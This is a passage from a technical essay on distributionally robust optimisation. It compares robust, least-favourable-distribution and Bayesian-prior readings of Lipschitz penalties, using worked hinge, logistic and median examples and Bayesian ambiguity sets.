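In their construction, Nature moves loss values instead of data points. The ball is centred on the distribution of the model's training losses, and its radius is the penalty εR, where ε is a coefficient and R is any non-negative function of the model. Nature's best response is to raise the average loss by exactly εR, for example by raising every training loss by that amount. The worst-case expected loss is therefore the average training loss plus the penalty.

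The theorem covers penalties that nobody would call robust. In the first section's example with two training points, the line has Lipschitz constant 3 and the constant prediction has Lipschitz constant 1. If R is one divided by the Lipschitz constant, which rewards steepness, and ε = 0.1, the penalised risks are 0 + 0.033 for the line and 0.15 + 0.1 for the constant, so the learner picks the line. This is still formally robust optimisation, with a smaller ball for the steeper model.

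When the uncertainty set depends on the model, the learner can choose a model that is worse at every outcome. Suppose one model has loss |y| and penalty 1, and another has loss |y| + 0.1 and penalty 0, so the learner picks the second. This cannot happen in the game that Grünwald and Dawid describe, because Nature's options there do not depend on the act.

Fonseca and Junca's finite-sample guarantee requires more than the equivalence does. It needs a constant α such that R + α is at least the Lipschitz constant of every model's loss, and it adds εα to the bound. For the penalty that rewards steepness, α must be at least 2.67, and the bound for the line is 0.033 + 0.267 = 0.30. If R is the Lipschitz constant itself, α can be zero, and the learner picks the constant prediction, with a bound of 0.25. (Both bounds assume that ε is large enough that the true distribution is within ε of the data.)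 The protection therefore comes from the link between the penalty and the Lipschitz constant, not from the robust interpretation alone.

### Least favourable distributions

Another way to defend a robust Bayes act is to show that it is a Bayes act against some distribution P* in Γ, so that a Bayesian who believed P* would choose it. This defence would be especially convincing if P* were also the worst distribution in Γ for that act, in which case the act and P* form a saddle point.

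Grünwald and Dawid connect saddle points with entropy. They define the generalised entropy H(P) as the lowest expected loss that any act can achieve against P:

H(P) = inf over acts a of L(P, a).

This measures how hard the decision remains for someone who knows P. For squared error, it is the variance. For logarithmic loss, where the act is a probability forecast and the loss is minus the log of the probability given to the actual outcome, it is Shannon's entropy. If a saddle point exists, the least favourable distribution P* has the highest entropy in Γ, and the robust act is a Bayes act against P*.

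In the first section's example with squared error and p between 0.2 and 0.6, the entropy p(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5. The Bayes act against this distribution is 0.5, the same answer as before.

Finding P* may not be enough to find the robust act. In the first section's guessing game, where Γ contains every distribution on 0 and 1, the entropy is highest when both outcomes have probability one half. Every guessing strategy, randomised or not, is a Bayes act against that distribution, but only guessing by a fair coin toss is robust.

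Kuhn and colleagues argue that a least favourable distribution makes the robust act more plausible, because the act then solves an ordinary decision problem for some distribution in the set. For a transport ball and a Lipschitz penalty, the existence of such a distribution depends on the loss. A simple example has one training point with input 1 and label +1, a model with score wx, fixed labels and r = 0.1.

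With the hinge loss, the regularised risk is max(0, 1 − w) + 0.1|w|. Its minimum is 0.1, at w = 1. A least favourable distribution leaves 95% of the probability at 1 and moves 5% to −1. Under this distribution, the expected loss for w between 0 and 1 is 0.95(1 − w) + 0.05(1 + w), which falls as w increases. The loss rises once w exceeds 1, so the robust act is the unique Bayes act against this distribution.

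With the logistic loss, the regularised risk is log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1|w|, which is lowest at w = log 9, or about 2.197. No least favourable distribution exists. The table shows what happens as Nature spends the full budget on moving less probability further:

| Probability moved | Destination | Bayes act w | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1 | 2.944 | 0.199 |
| 0.01 | −9 | 2.303 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | −99 | 2.207 | 0.323 |
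| Limit | none | 2.197 | 0.325 |

The robust act, w = 2.197, is not a Bayes act against any distribution in the ball. At this weight, the derivative of the training loss with respect to w is −0.1. Moving a unit of probability a distance t raises the derivative by less than t, so a budget of 0.1 cannot bring it to zero. A Bayesian who believed in any distribution in the ball would therefore prefer a larger weight. The robust act is only a limit of Bayes acts against distributions that place ever smaller probabilities on ever more remote inputs.

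Shafiee and colleagues study transport balls when the set of decisions is convex and the loss is convex in the decision. Under mild conditions, including a limit on how freely decisions can tend to infinity, they show that a robust act exists and that its worst-case risk equals the supremum of the entropy over the ball. Their theorem also gives a least favourable distribution if the loss grows more slowly than the transportation cost and the cost, the loss and the reference distribution meet some regularity conditions.

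If the cost is a norm, a convex loss on the whole space meets the growth condition only if it is constant, because a convex loss that rises at all keeps rising at least linearly. Without the condition, a least favourable distribution may exist, as in the hinge example, or may not, as in the logistic example. If the cost in the logistic example is squared distance, the condition holds and a least favourable distribution exists, but the penalty is no longer the Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore gives a Bayesian defence of some robust acts, but not of those for which the Lipschitz equality is exact and non-trivial.

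A least favourable distribution also has to be difficult for every model the learner could choose, whereas an ordinary adversarial example targets a single model. In an image-classification experiment, Shafiee and colleagues computed worst-case images of both kinds. The images aimed at the robust model fooled only the algorithm, while those from the least favourable distribution could also deceive a person.

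### When robustness changes nothing

The argument can hold in full without affecting the decision, as in the earlier example of a learner who announces a number a and incurs the loss |a − y|. If the observations are 0, 1 and 5, the robust Bayes act is the median, 1, for every radius, and its average training loss is 5/3.

Changing the order of the Wasserstein distance doesn't help, because for every order from 1 to ∞ the worst case adds the radius, measured in units of distance, to every act's risk.

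A least favourable distribution exists here too. With r = 1, Nature can produce it by moving the observation at 5 to 8, which raises the median's average loss to 8/3 and leaves the median at 1. The robust act is a Bayes act against this distribution, but it is also a Bayes act against the original data.

An uncertainty set that reweights the observations does change the decision. With a χ² ball of radius 0.25, the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus half its standard deviation. This is 1.67 + 0.85 = 2.52 for a = 1 and 2 + 0.41 = 2.41 for a = 2, so the learner chooses a = 2 instead of the median, a = 1.

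If the median predicts well in such a problem, that gives no evidence about r, the order of the distance or whether the learner needed robustness at all.

### The penalty as a prior

Bayesian statistics offers another interpretation of a penalty, as the logarithm of a prior on the weights. Logistic regression is the simplest case because its loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the observed label. Multiplying the regularised risk by N gives

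sum of the training losses + N · r · ‖w‖_*.

If the prior density is proportional to exp(−N · r · ‖w‖_*), this is the negative log posterior density up to a constant, and the regularised weights are the posterior mode. With an ℓ∞ cost on the inputs, the penalty is an ℓ1 norm and the prior on each weight is a Laplace distribution.

The robust and Bayesian interpretations give the same objective for a given r but imply different rules for setting it. A prior fixed before the data arrive keeps N · r constant, so r must shrink in proportion to 1/N. Several of the robust rules in the section on the size of the ball shrink r in proportion to 1/√N. With 10,000 training points and r = 0.01, N · r is 100, and the Laplace prior has an average absolute weight of 0.01. With a million points and r = 0.001, the average is 0.001. Under these rules, a Bayesian would have to become more confident that the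 weights are small because the sample is larger.

The interpretations also explain feature-specific costs differently. A high cost for changing a feature lowers the penalty on its weight. The robust interpretation is that the feature's values are reliable, while the Bayesian interpretation is that a large weight on the feature is plausible.

Unlike the robust account, the Bayesian one doesn't need a convex loss, but it does need a likelihood. The hinge loss does not supply one directly, because the values of e^(−loss) for the two labels sum to 0.74 at a score of 0 and 1.14 at a score of 1, whereas probabilities would sum to 1. The posterior mode is also not generally a Bayes act for the prediction loss, so a Bayesian who wants the best prediction would average over the posterior instead of using its most likely weights.

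The success of a Lipschitz penalty is also not evidence for one account over the other. A learner could use the penalty because the data may shift or because steep functions are rare in the problem at hand, and would train the same model in either case for the same r.

### Sets built from a posterior

A learner can also combine the two approaches by using a posterior to construct the uncertainty set, which is then called a Bayesian ambiguity set. The learner chooses a family of distributions P_θ for the data and a prior for θ, then computes the posterior. One such set contains every distribution ν whose KL divergence from P_θ, averaged over the posterior for θ, is at most ρ. Another is a KL ball around the posterior predictive distribution, the average of the P_θ over the posterior.

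A normal model shows how the set based on average divergence works. Let each outcome be normal with unknown mean θ and known variance σ², and let the posterior for θ have mean m and variance τ². Averaging the squared distance (y − θ)² over the posterior gives (y − m)² + τ², so the average divergence is

KL(ν, N(m, σ²)) + τ²/(2σ²).

The set is therefore a KL ball around the fitted normal distribution, with radius R = ρ − τ²/(2σ²). If ρ is less than τ²/(2σ²), the set is empty.

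This ball contains distributions with outcomes that never occurred in the sample, unlike a KL ball around the empirical distribution. It is also closely related to transport. An inequality of Michel Talagrand implies that every distribution in it is within Wasserstein distance σ√(2R) of the fitted one. For any Lipschitz loss,

worst-case risk ≤ expected loss under N(m, σ²) + σ√(2R) · lip(f),

with equality when the loss is affine. A Lipschitz penalty can thus arise from a set whose definition does not mention transport.

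With a flat prior, τ² is σ²/N. Keeping ρ fixed as N grows would slightly enlarge the ball, because uncertainty about θ accounts for less of ρ. Setting ρ = 1/N instead gives R = 1/(2N) and a penalty coefficient of σ/√N, which shrinks at the same rate as the less conservative rules for the transport ball.

A Bayesian ambiguity set takes its centre and shape from the model, the prior and the data, so the learner has fewer choices to make than with a transport ball, whose ground cost needs its own justification. The learner must still choose the KL divergence and ρ, and must trust the model enough to put it at the centre of the set. If the true distribution has much heavier tails than a normal distribution, its divergence from every P_θ can be infinite, and then no value of ρ brings it into the set.
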